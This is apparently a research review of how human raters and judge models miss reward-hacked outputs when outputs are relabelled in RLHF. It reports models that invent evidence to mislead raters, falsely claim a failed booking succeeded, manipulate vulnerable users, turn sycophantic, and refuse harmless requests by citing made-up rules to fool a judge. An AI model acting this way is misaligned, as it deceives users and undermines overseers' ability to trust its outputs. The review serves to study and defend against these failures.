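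The estimate depends heavily on whether the judges' errors are independent. A judge's average error rate is half the disagreement rate, or 4.8%, plus the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. If their errors are independent, that share is only about 0.25%. But if both judges missed well-hidden errors in 5% of the proofs, the error rate would be about 10%, with no change in how often the judges agree. Such errors may be more common in exploited proofs.

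Experts may also agree less on more specialised material. *GTBench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.57 and 0.52, one for each way of prompting the models, between two experts who graded models' answers in graduate-level graph theory. The equivalent figure for the competition proofs is about 0.8.

In medicine, the evidence on invented content is thin. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 model-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. One such case is not enough to establish a detection rate.

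The audit also found six omissions. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, explains that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what isn't there. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were accidental, whereas a policy in training might learn to omit information because reviewers tend to miss omissions.

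### What more time, tools and raters can repair

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why their contractors missed bugs. The most important was that unaided contractors made fewer comments, followed by a lack of specialist knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. More time might lead to fuller reviews, although these contractors already spent most of an hour on each item. Extra time would help less when a rater doesn't know how a library should behave.

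The contractors could also run the code and look things up, but they still missed many bugs. Running a program shows raters how it behaves only on the inputs they try, so they will miss a bug that appears with one unusual input unless they think to test that input.

Reference material helps raters most when it identifies the fault. Contractors often disagreed about which of two code reviews was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. A new exploit has no such description until somebody diagnoses it.

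Raters can often recognise a fault that they would not have found alone. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. McAleese and colleagues had second contractors rate answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Without help, the second contractors gave only 6% a poor rating. When a model critic had identified a problem and they could read its critique, they substantially lowered the rating of 24%. Some of this difference comes from selection, because the second figure covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Still, the 6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many "flawless" answers have serious faults, since two unaided raters can miss the same faults.

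Adding raters can help because people look in different places. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience reviewed small programs with deliberately inserted faults. The 24 unaided reviews commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's comments. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both groups, so the unaided reviews overlapped less. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the model's comments led developers to find more minor faults but did not increase the number of serious faults they found.

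Majority voting can waste this variety. Suppose each of three raters has a 40% chance of spotting a bug, independently of the others. At least two of them spot it only 35% of the time, so the majority does worse than a single rater. If one report is enough to reject the output, they catch the bug 78% of the time. Nahum and colleagues tried such a rule with their crowd workers, labelling a text inconsistent if any worker marked it so. This kind of rule also rejects more good outputs. If each rater wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, at least one of the three will reject about 27% of them. Developers can reduce these false rejections by asking the rater who reports a bug to demonstrate it, for example with an input that makes the program fail.

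Voting works better when each rater is usually right and their errors are independent. If each accepts 20% of exploited outputs, a majority of three accepts about 10%. But suppose every rater misses the same 10% of exploited outputs, and these account for half of each rater's mistakes. A majority of three then accepts about 13%, and adding raters can't bring the figure below 10%. To catch the rest, developers need someone who knows something the other raters don't, or a different kind of check.

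## Do models trained on human feedback learn to convince raters?

Raters miss many faults even when nobody has tried to hide them, and training on human feedback might make them miss more, because a reward model can miss the same faults they do. Researchers on both sides of the main dispute accept that this can happen, but they disagree about whether one influential experiment shows it happening in ordinary training.

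Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on reading comprehension and programming, then hired people to judge their answers. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but raters accepted far more of their wrong answers. They call this U-Sophistry, with the U short for "unintended", because the model becomes better at misleading people even though its developers use ordinary data and rewards. They contrast it with earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately prompted, trained or rewarded a model to behave badly.

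### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an output is correct. The human reward depends on whether a rater with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, usually produced by a reward model, because having a person rate every output would cost too much.

The policy receives only the training reward and never sees a rater's verdict. Many exploits of that reward would not fool a person. One earlier summarisation model, for instance, earned high scores with barely readable text. To mislead raters, a policy has to exploit mistakes that both the training reward and people make.

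For reading comprehension, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, built on Llama-2-7B, had to choose an option and argue for it. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.

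For programming, the researchers used APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. The policy was another 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B. In a pilot study, raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters' approach by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests, defined as the two that the most programs from the original model could pass.

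This reward matched the raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts.

### More approval without more accuracy

The raters for the reading task were 35 freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The raters for the code task were 10 university students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for code, but dropped those who did badly or cheated in a training phase. Some of those dropped from the reading task had always agreed with the model's arguments.

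Raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions in each dataset, without knowing which version of the model had written them. No rater saw a question twice. Raters checking answers about a passage had three minutes and could consult the passage, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read in full. Raters checking code had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Raters reported how confident they were that each output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

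| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Raters who judged the policy trained against the task-specific reward model were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

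The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increases. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions per setting. If one rater judged each output, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points either way. The increases are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

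Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain, since it comes from only 10 people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Code raters spent 558 seconds on programs from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

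As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward and had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the larger rise, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The control is more informative for code than for reading comprehension, where the true reward depended only on the chosen option. Training therefore did not reward the policy for arguing more persuasively, and raters often said they were unsure. A reward for both correct answers and convincing arguments might have led raters to accept more wrong answers.

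### How the trained models misled raters

In reading comprehension, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. For a question about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with quotations full of made-up economic statistics. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The trained model also picked real but misleading fragments from the passage, which can mislead even a rater who checks the quotations.

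Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes defended one option and ended by supporting the other, which raters noticed. Afterward, it usually supported the same option throughout. Raters had used inconsistency as a sign of error, and training made that sign less common even though the errors remained.

In programming, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all the tests a rater wrote, typically three to five, while wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test. On one problem, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full APPS tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58.3%.

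The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied on their tests instead of following the logic. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding those mistakes is good programming, but it left raters with fewer clues that a program was wrong.

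Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a probe, a simple classifier trained on this activity, to identify almost perfectly the bad programs from a model they had deliberately trained to write them. But a similar probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to satisfy the two simplest tests.

### A policy and a reward model without the story

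In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that errors in the training set-up may have produced much of this effect. They agree that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how far models act on that incentive in normal training.

They first reran the original code for reading comprehension with the general reward model. Reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model chose B 88.5% of the time, so it did not seem to be basing its answers on the story.

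Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, around a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86–88% as insufficient. GPT-4o could make mistakes, but it chose the right answer 92–95% of the time when given the full story, so the estimate is probably fairly accurate.

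The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so they could not tell a genuine quotation from an invented one and could only score how plausible the answer and argument seemed. The policy usually had too little information to answer correctly, and its reward model could not penalise it for making things up.

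Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switching from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B because the older model could not process texts that long. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt to show whether each quotation appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

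To find out which change mattered, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but cut the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

This second result weakens one of their claims. They write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original set-up, yet they saw no hacking when they left that information out again. The new base model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but they did not test these separately. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, and they had a limited academic budget.

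Their definition of reward hacking is also stricter than U-Sophistry, the behavior Wen and colleagues set out to study. U-Sophistry requires approval to rise by more than correctness does. A policy whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance would show U-Sophistry, but would not count as hacking under the stricter definition.

The critique has other limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three original settings, and they hired no raters. Their improved policy still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept the wrong ones. Training with full information could make a model more accurate but also make its remaining errors more convincing.

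They found milder problems in programming. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense programs that are harder to read. They did not train a corrected model for this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

### Did the blind reward model represent a busy rater?

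Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limitations were deliberate. A person with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so they withheld the story to simulate that kind of supervision. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to do the same. They also noted that they had never prompted the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

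Their argument about time is reasonable for some kinds of rating. A rater who assesses a long, heavily sourced report may check no sources, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to reward plausibility. But a reward model that isn't given the story represents a rater who never looks at the source, whereas the readers in their experiment had three minutes to look. The task-specific reward model learned from the verdicts of readers in an earlier study, who had help from debates between models and a tool that checked quotations against the story.

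The argument about cut stories is less convincing. A developer with limited computing power might well shorten inputs, but would normally try to avoid questions the policy could no longer answer. Training on such questions gives the policy little chance to improve at the task.

The two groups also disagree about disclosure. Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper does not mention these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Readers could easily assume that the story was left out of both lists as shorthand. The paper does not mention shortening the stories.

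### What survives for reading comprehension

The critique does not undermine the human measurements. Raters accepted 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers, compared with 41–47% before training. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to persuade a reward model that can't check facts, and that this persuasiveness carries over to people who have only three minutes to check them.

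The study does not show that a well-run training process would produce the same kind of policy. The reward model gave higher scores to plausible arguments because it had no evidence to check them against, and the policy could seldom do better than guess. Both problems push training towards persuasion. The increase of about 24 points is therefore a poor predictor for systems where the policy and the scorer have the full source.

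The result is still relevant wherever scorers don't have the source. For example, a developer might train a research assistant on ratings from people who read only its final summary. Those raters can't tell which claims the assistant's sources support, so the reward model trained on their ratings won't learn to distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones.

### What survives for code

The programming result is more robust to the critique because the policy had the full problem in about two thirds of cases, and the training reward measured something real about each program. If the true-reward control run had the same length limits, as seems likely, those limits also can't explain why false acceptance rose so much more when the reward used only two tests.

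But this was hardly training on human feedback, since no person's verdict on a program entered the reward. The reward came from two easy tests, which the researchers chose because raters tended to write easy tests. Models trained to pass them often wrote programs that fooled raters, which is close to what one would expect even if the models had no skill at persuasion.

Suppose half of a model's wrong programs fail on simple inputs and half fail only on unusual ones. A rater who tries simple inputs will catch the first half and miss the rest. Training on simple tests removes the programs the rater would have caught. Most of the remaining wrong programs are ones the rater misses, so the rater accepts a larger share of them, even if the model never learns to write a more deceptive program.

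The less readable code might be a sign that the model learned to convince raters, but Wen and colleagues did not establish that it caused the raters' mistakes. The model may have written complicated code with special cases because that was an easy way to pass simple tests. The limit on program length could also have discouraged helper functions.

The cause makes little difference to relabelling, since either way these raters overlook many of the same bugs as the training reward.

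### Feedback from users

A user who presses a thumbs-up button usually has no rating instructions or reference answer, and may simply like that the model agreed with them. A developer can train paid raters, give them evidence and check their work. Evidence that models learn to manipulate users therefore doesn't show that models will fool paid raters to the same extent.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback from simulated users, played by other language models. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals. Micah Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the rater experiment, which is one reason the critique carefully separates user feedback from rater feedback.

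In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error. The simulated user could not see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned it. Over training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. No user in that position could check the claim, so it could fool even users who weren't unusually gullible.

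In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made only some users easy to manipulate. Even when these made up 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them from how they described themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave other users appropriate advice. A developer who checked an average sample of its conversations could easily miss this.

Williams and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that harmful answers could earn good feedback from simulated users, and they acknowledge that this feedback is unrealistic for many real users. They show that a policy can find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but they can't estimate from simulated users how common it is.

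OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o provides less controlled evidence, but it involved real users. In late April 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

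OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the model's training, since both relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it, and the automatic evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

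This is good evidence that training on users' feedback can contribute to such a failure in a widely used product. How much the new reward contributed is unclear, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The case is also weak evidence about paid raters. The testers' unease suggests that experienced people can notice something wrong even when users approve, but they did not identify the problem clearly enough to stop the release.

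### People who rate an answer before its consequences

In *RLHS*, a study with human participants, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between approval and real benefit. Customers in an online shop relied on a chatbot for product information. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B to earn good ratings at the end of a conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated customer had learned whether the purchase met their needs. A larger language model supplied the ratings for both.

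The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the chatbots. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could not see whether a product met it. Participants rated the conversation after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone gave a second rating out of 5.

| Chatbot's training feedback | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Share who regretted buying |
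|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Participants initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one led many more of them to make purchases they regretted. Their immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases served them. They could tell the difference between the chatbots once they knew how their purchases had turned out.

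The training feedback came from a model, so this experiment does not show what a chatbot would learn from real customers. Liang and colleagues also did not test the original model on people, so it is unclear how much misleading advice the training added. They did show that people can rate honest and misleading advice similarly when they lack the information to tell the two apart.

AI assistants can also convince people of false claims without being trained to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned assistants an answer to defend, which was sometimes false. The assistants changed participants' minds in favour of false answers, and the study did not find them significantly more persuasive when they defended true ones. Assistants that had been helpful in earlier rounds were more persuasive than unhelpful ones. A rater who has seen many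 good outputs from a policy may likewise become too trusting, though the participants in this study were not professional raters.

### When the same kind of rater relabels the outputs

If a developer notices that its policy has been exploiting the reward model and hires raters like those in the original experiment to relabel the outputs, their false acceptance rate could be even higher than in the experiment. Wen and colleagues drew their questions at random from large groups, but the success of relabelling depends on how often raters accept bad outputs that the reward model scored highly.

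In the programming task, an exploited output is a wrong program that passes both simple tests. The 47.9% false acceptance rate also includes wrong programs that fail one of those tests, and raters who write similar tests would catch many of these. Raters therefore probably accept more than 47.9% of exploited outputs.

Even at the error rates measured in the experiment, many exploits would remain in the corrected data. Suppose that 80% of the outputs sent for relabelling are exploits and that raters wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. About 57% of the outputs they approve would be exploits at the false acceptance rate from before training, 29.6%, and about 68% at the rate after training, 47.9%. At the 70.2% rate from reading comprehension, the share would be about 76%, close to the original 80%, so approval would be very weak evidence that an output is good.

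The raters' mistakes would also be systematic, so the retrained reward model could learn to favour invented statistics, for example. Each refresh round would then train the policy against a reward model that imitates these raters more closely, whereas in the original experiment the policy never learned from their verdicts. None of these studies has tested several such rounds.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving relabellers information that the reward model lacked. For reading comprehension, they can provide the full source, enough time to use it and a tool that checks quotations. The tool would catch invented statistics, but a rater would still have to notice a genuine quotation taken out of context. For advice, developers can show raters what happened next. The shoppers who lowered their ratings after learning the outcome were in effect relabelling their own conversations, without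 any extra training.

Developers should also be careful how they present the policy's own argument to raters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which corresponds to the share of exploits among the outputs a relabeller approves. Participants accepted more answers when they could read a model's reasoning or explanation. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when explanations supported the answer and lowest when they gave points for and against it. A relabeller who reads only the policy's defence of its answer is in a similar position to the participants who saw supportive explanations. Developers could hide that defence until the rater has judged the answer independently, or have another model argue against the answer.

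## Larger judge models as relabellers

A judge model can read a whole source document in seconds and check the last output of the day as carefully as the first, so some of the reasons human raters accept bad work don't apply to it. But it makes other mistakes, some of them unlike any human rater's. For example, several widely used judges have accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

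### What the judge sees and returns

If developers have a correct answer, they can give it to the judge as a reference, and the judge only has to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Without a reference, the judge must work out the answer itself or go by how convincing the response looks. A prompt that includes a reference can leave out the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of ways to check mathematical answers, includes one prompt that shows the judge only the reference and the policy's extracted answer, and another that adds the original problem.

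A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. Pairwise verdicts suit a Bradley–Terry reward model, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Eight responses need eight pointwise scores but 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a policy with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one. Relabelling needs fewer comparisons, because developers can pair each suspect output with one sound response. But if both responses are exploits, a pairwise judge still has to prefer one, whereas a pointwise judge can give both a low score.

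The judge can also give its label immediately or write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning usually improves accuracy on ordinary test sets, but its effect on reward-hacked outputs is less consistent.

### How a policy can fool a judge it never meets

A judge that only relabels outputs does not score the policy during training, so the policy is not optimised directly against the judge. But the retrained reward model has learned the judge's labels, including the wrong ones, and the policy can exploit those errors.

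This pressure is indirect because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge. If the policy exploits a flaw that exists only in the copy, the judge can still label the resulting outputs as bad.

Liu and colleagues observed both outcomes. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, label about 164,000 responses with scores from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it. They then trained policies against these small judges for up to 1,200 steps. The large judge graded the finished policies but gave no rewards during policy training.

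Some of the small judges learned only to predict the score. Policies soon received close to the maximum score from these judges, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies rose and then fell. Using a larger judge of this kind, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Other small judges learned to reproduce the large judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against these small judges also earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had stopped answering the prompts. It refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that banned what the user had asked for, and added a note praising its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect this trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

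GPT-4.1 accepted similar outputs. It is one of the standard judges for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder general prompts. A policy trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same two parts. Policies built on two Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting policy. Most human raters would presumably reject a refusal to write a harmless essay immediately.

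A conventional reward model resembles the small judges that learned only scores. In those runs, gpt-oss-120b gave the exploited outputs low marks, so it could have relabelled them correctly and repaired the small judges. Each repair would remove only the exploits that the relabeller can recognise. Repeated repairs could lead to something like the refusing policy, but Liu and colleagues ran no refresh rounds, so nobody knows how many it would take.

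Agreement on ordinary outputs did not reveal this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge trained only on scores reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge also trained on the reasoning reached 85.9. The researchers also trained judges that reasoned in their own way and learned only from the correct scores. Policies exploited these much as they exploited the judges that did not reason. Imitating the large judge's reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than reasoning itself. A reward model trained on a relabeller's reasoning may score more like the relabeller but also share more of its blind spots.

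### Fluent wrong answers

The experiments above had no objective measure of quality. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, so a program could identify wrong answers that the judge had accepted. The policies were two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

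The judges' parameters stayed fixed during training. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the judges accepted 16–56% of wrong answers at the start and 47–99% in steps 101 to 150. The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy on separate problems was 33% before training.

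| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |

No combination improved the policy's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge's quality.

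The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent and contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang and a language-model agent looked for the first error in each of 220 such answers. It was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 answers and an arithmetic slip in 54. In nearly every combination, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the policy had not simply learned to write more.

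A few correct answers were counted as wrong because the program that extracted the final number misread them. A check of 300 accepted answers found 17 such errors. Twelve came from the larger policy paired with the Qwen2.5-7B judge, so the 54% false acceptance rate for that pair is slightly too high.

### Whether a larger judge helps

Within each model family, policies fooled larger judges less. To compare judges that started from different error rates, Wang divided the rise in false acceptance by the largest possible rise. For the smaller policy, this "fooled fraction" was 0.98 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 with the 3-billion one and 0.37 with the 7-billion one. The advantage of larger judges was less certain in the OLMo-2 family, where the two judges also came from different releases.

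Across model families, a judge's size was a poor guide to its fooled fraction. Among judges with 7–8 billion parameters, the fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. A judge's ability to separate the policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training was a better guide, with a rank correlation of −0.69 with the fooled fraction (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

A judge's own quality may matter more than its lead over the policy, although Wang tested only 12 judge-policy combinations, too few to separate the two statistically. The 3-billion-parameter judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times the size of the larger one. The gap in measured skill was also wider in the first combination. Yet the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in about 26 steps, and the larger policy took about 90.

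The models were very small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters for the policies and 8 billion for the judges. All the problems came from one easy dataset, and each combination had only two to four runs. The judges answered in one word, without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

The judges also supplied the reward directly, so the policy was optimised against them more strongly than it would be against a relabeller. The false acceptance rates late in training are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for one refresh round. However, the starting rates could underestimate how often a relabeller would accept reward-hacked answers, because they were measured on ordinary wrong answers.

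### Errors shared between model families

When a second model relabels outputs, it matters whether the outputs that fooled the first model also fool the second. Wang gave a Llama-3.2-3B judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. The negative fraction means the Llama judge accepted them less often than it accepted the policy's wrong answers from before training. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge to some extent, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. Some of these were right answers that the program had misread.

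Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports more transfer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers without a reference, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer in a compact format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Over training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed the same.

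Zhou then had other judges score the answers. The table gives their false acceptance rates in one of the three runs. The last column applies Wang's measure to these rates.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
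| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.20 |

On this measure, the Llama judge's result falls within the range that Wang found, so the two studies agree more closely than they first appear to. The Gemma judge did much worse, even though it and the policy came from different developers. A relabeller from another model family may help, but developers have to test the particular model.

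Requiring judges from all three families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. Each judge alone accepted so many wrong answers that all three would have accepted about 47% of them even if their errors had been independent. Their errors were positively correlated, which raised the figure to 55%. The average over three runs was 65%.

Zhou also used the three judges' unanimous approval as the reward. Their joint false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%, and a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. The policy had learned to write answers that language models in general would judge correct. A panel of relabellers could have the same effect on a policy through the reward model, though more slowly.

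Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges also share errors, but their finding concerns ordinary responses. None of the training experiments in this section used the newest closed models as judges, so it is not yet known how often such models accept outputs that a policy has optimised.

### Having the judge solve the problem first

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's was a much better defence than adding judges. On a set of 128 problems, the Qwen3-4B judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, and Zhou concludes that it had been anchoring on that answer.

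A judge can also solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer, after which a program accepts only an exact match. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong)

Here the judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. The measured rate was about 1%, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers. When Zhou used this method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs.

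These conditions were favourable because the judge could solve most of the problems, whereas the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about a fifth. The method helps less on harder tasks and can make a weak judge worse. In a programming experiment, Zhou had each judge choose from 16 programs per problem and compared its approval rate for the chosen programs with the share that passed the tests. Having the judge write its own solution first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

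The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Two good essays on one subject will not match, so a judge can't detect a bad essay by writing its own. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a list of criteria before it reads the output, but does not test this.

### Near-empty answers that pass

A judge model can mark empty responses as correct even when it has a reference answer, which should make its task much easier. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and produced only the kind of stock phrase that introduces a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these phrases as correct.

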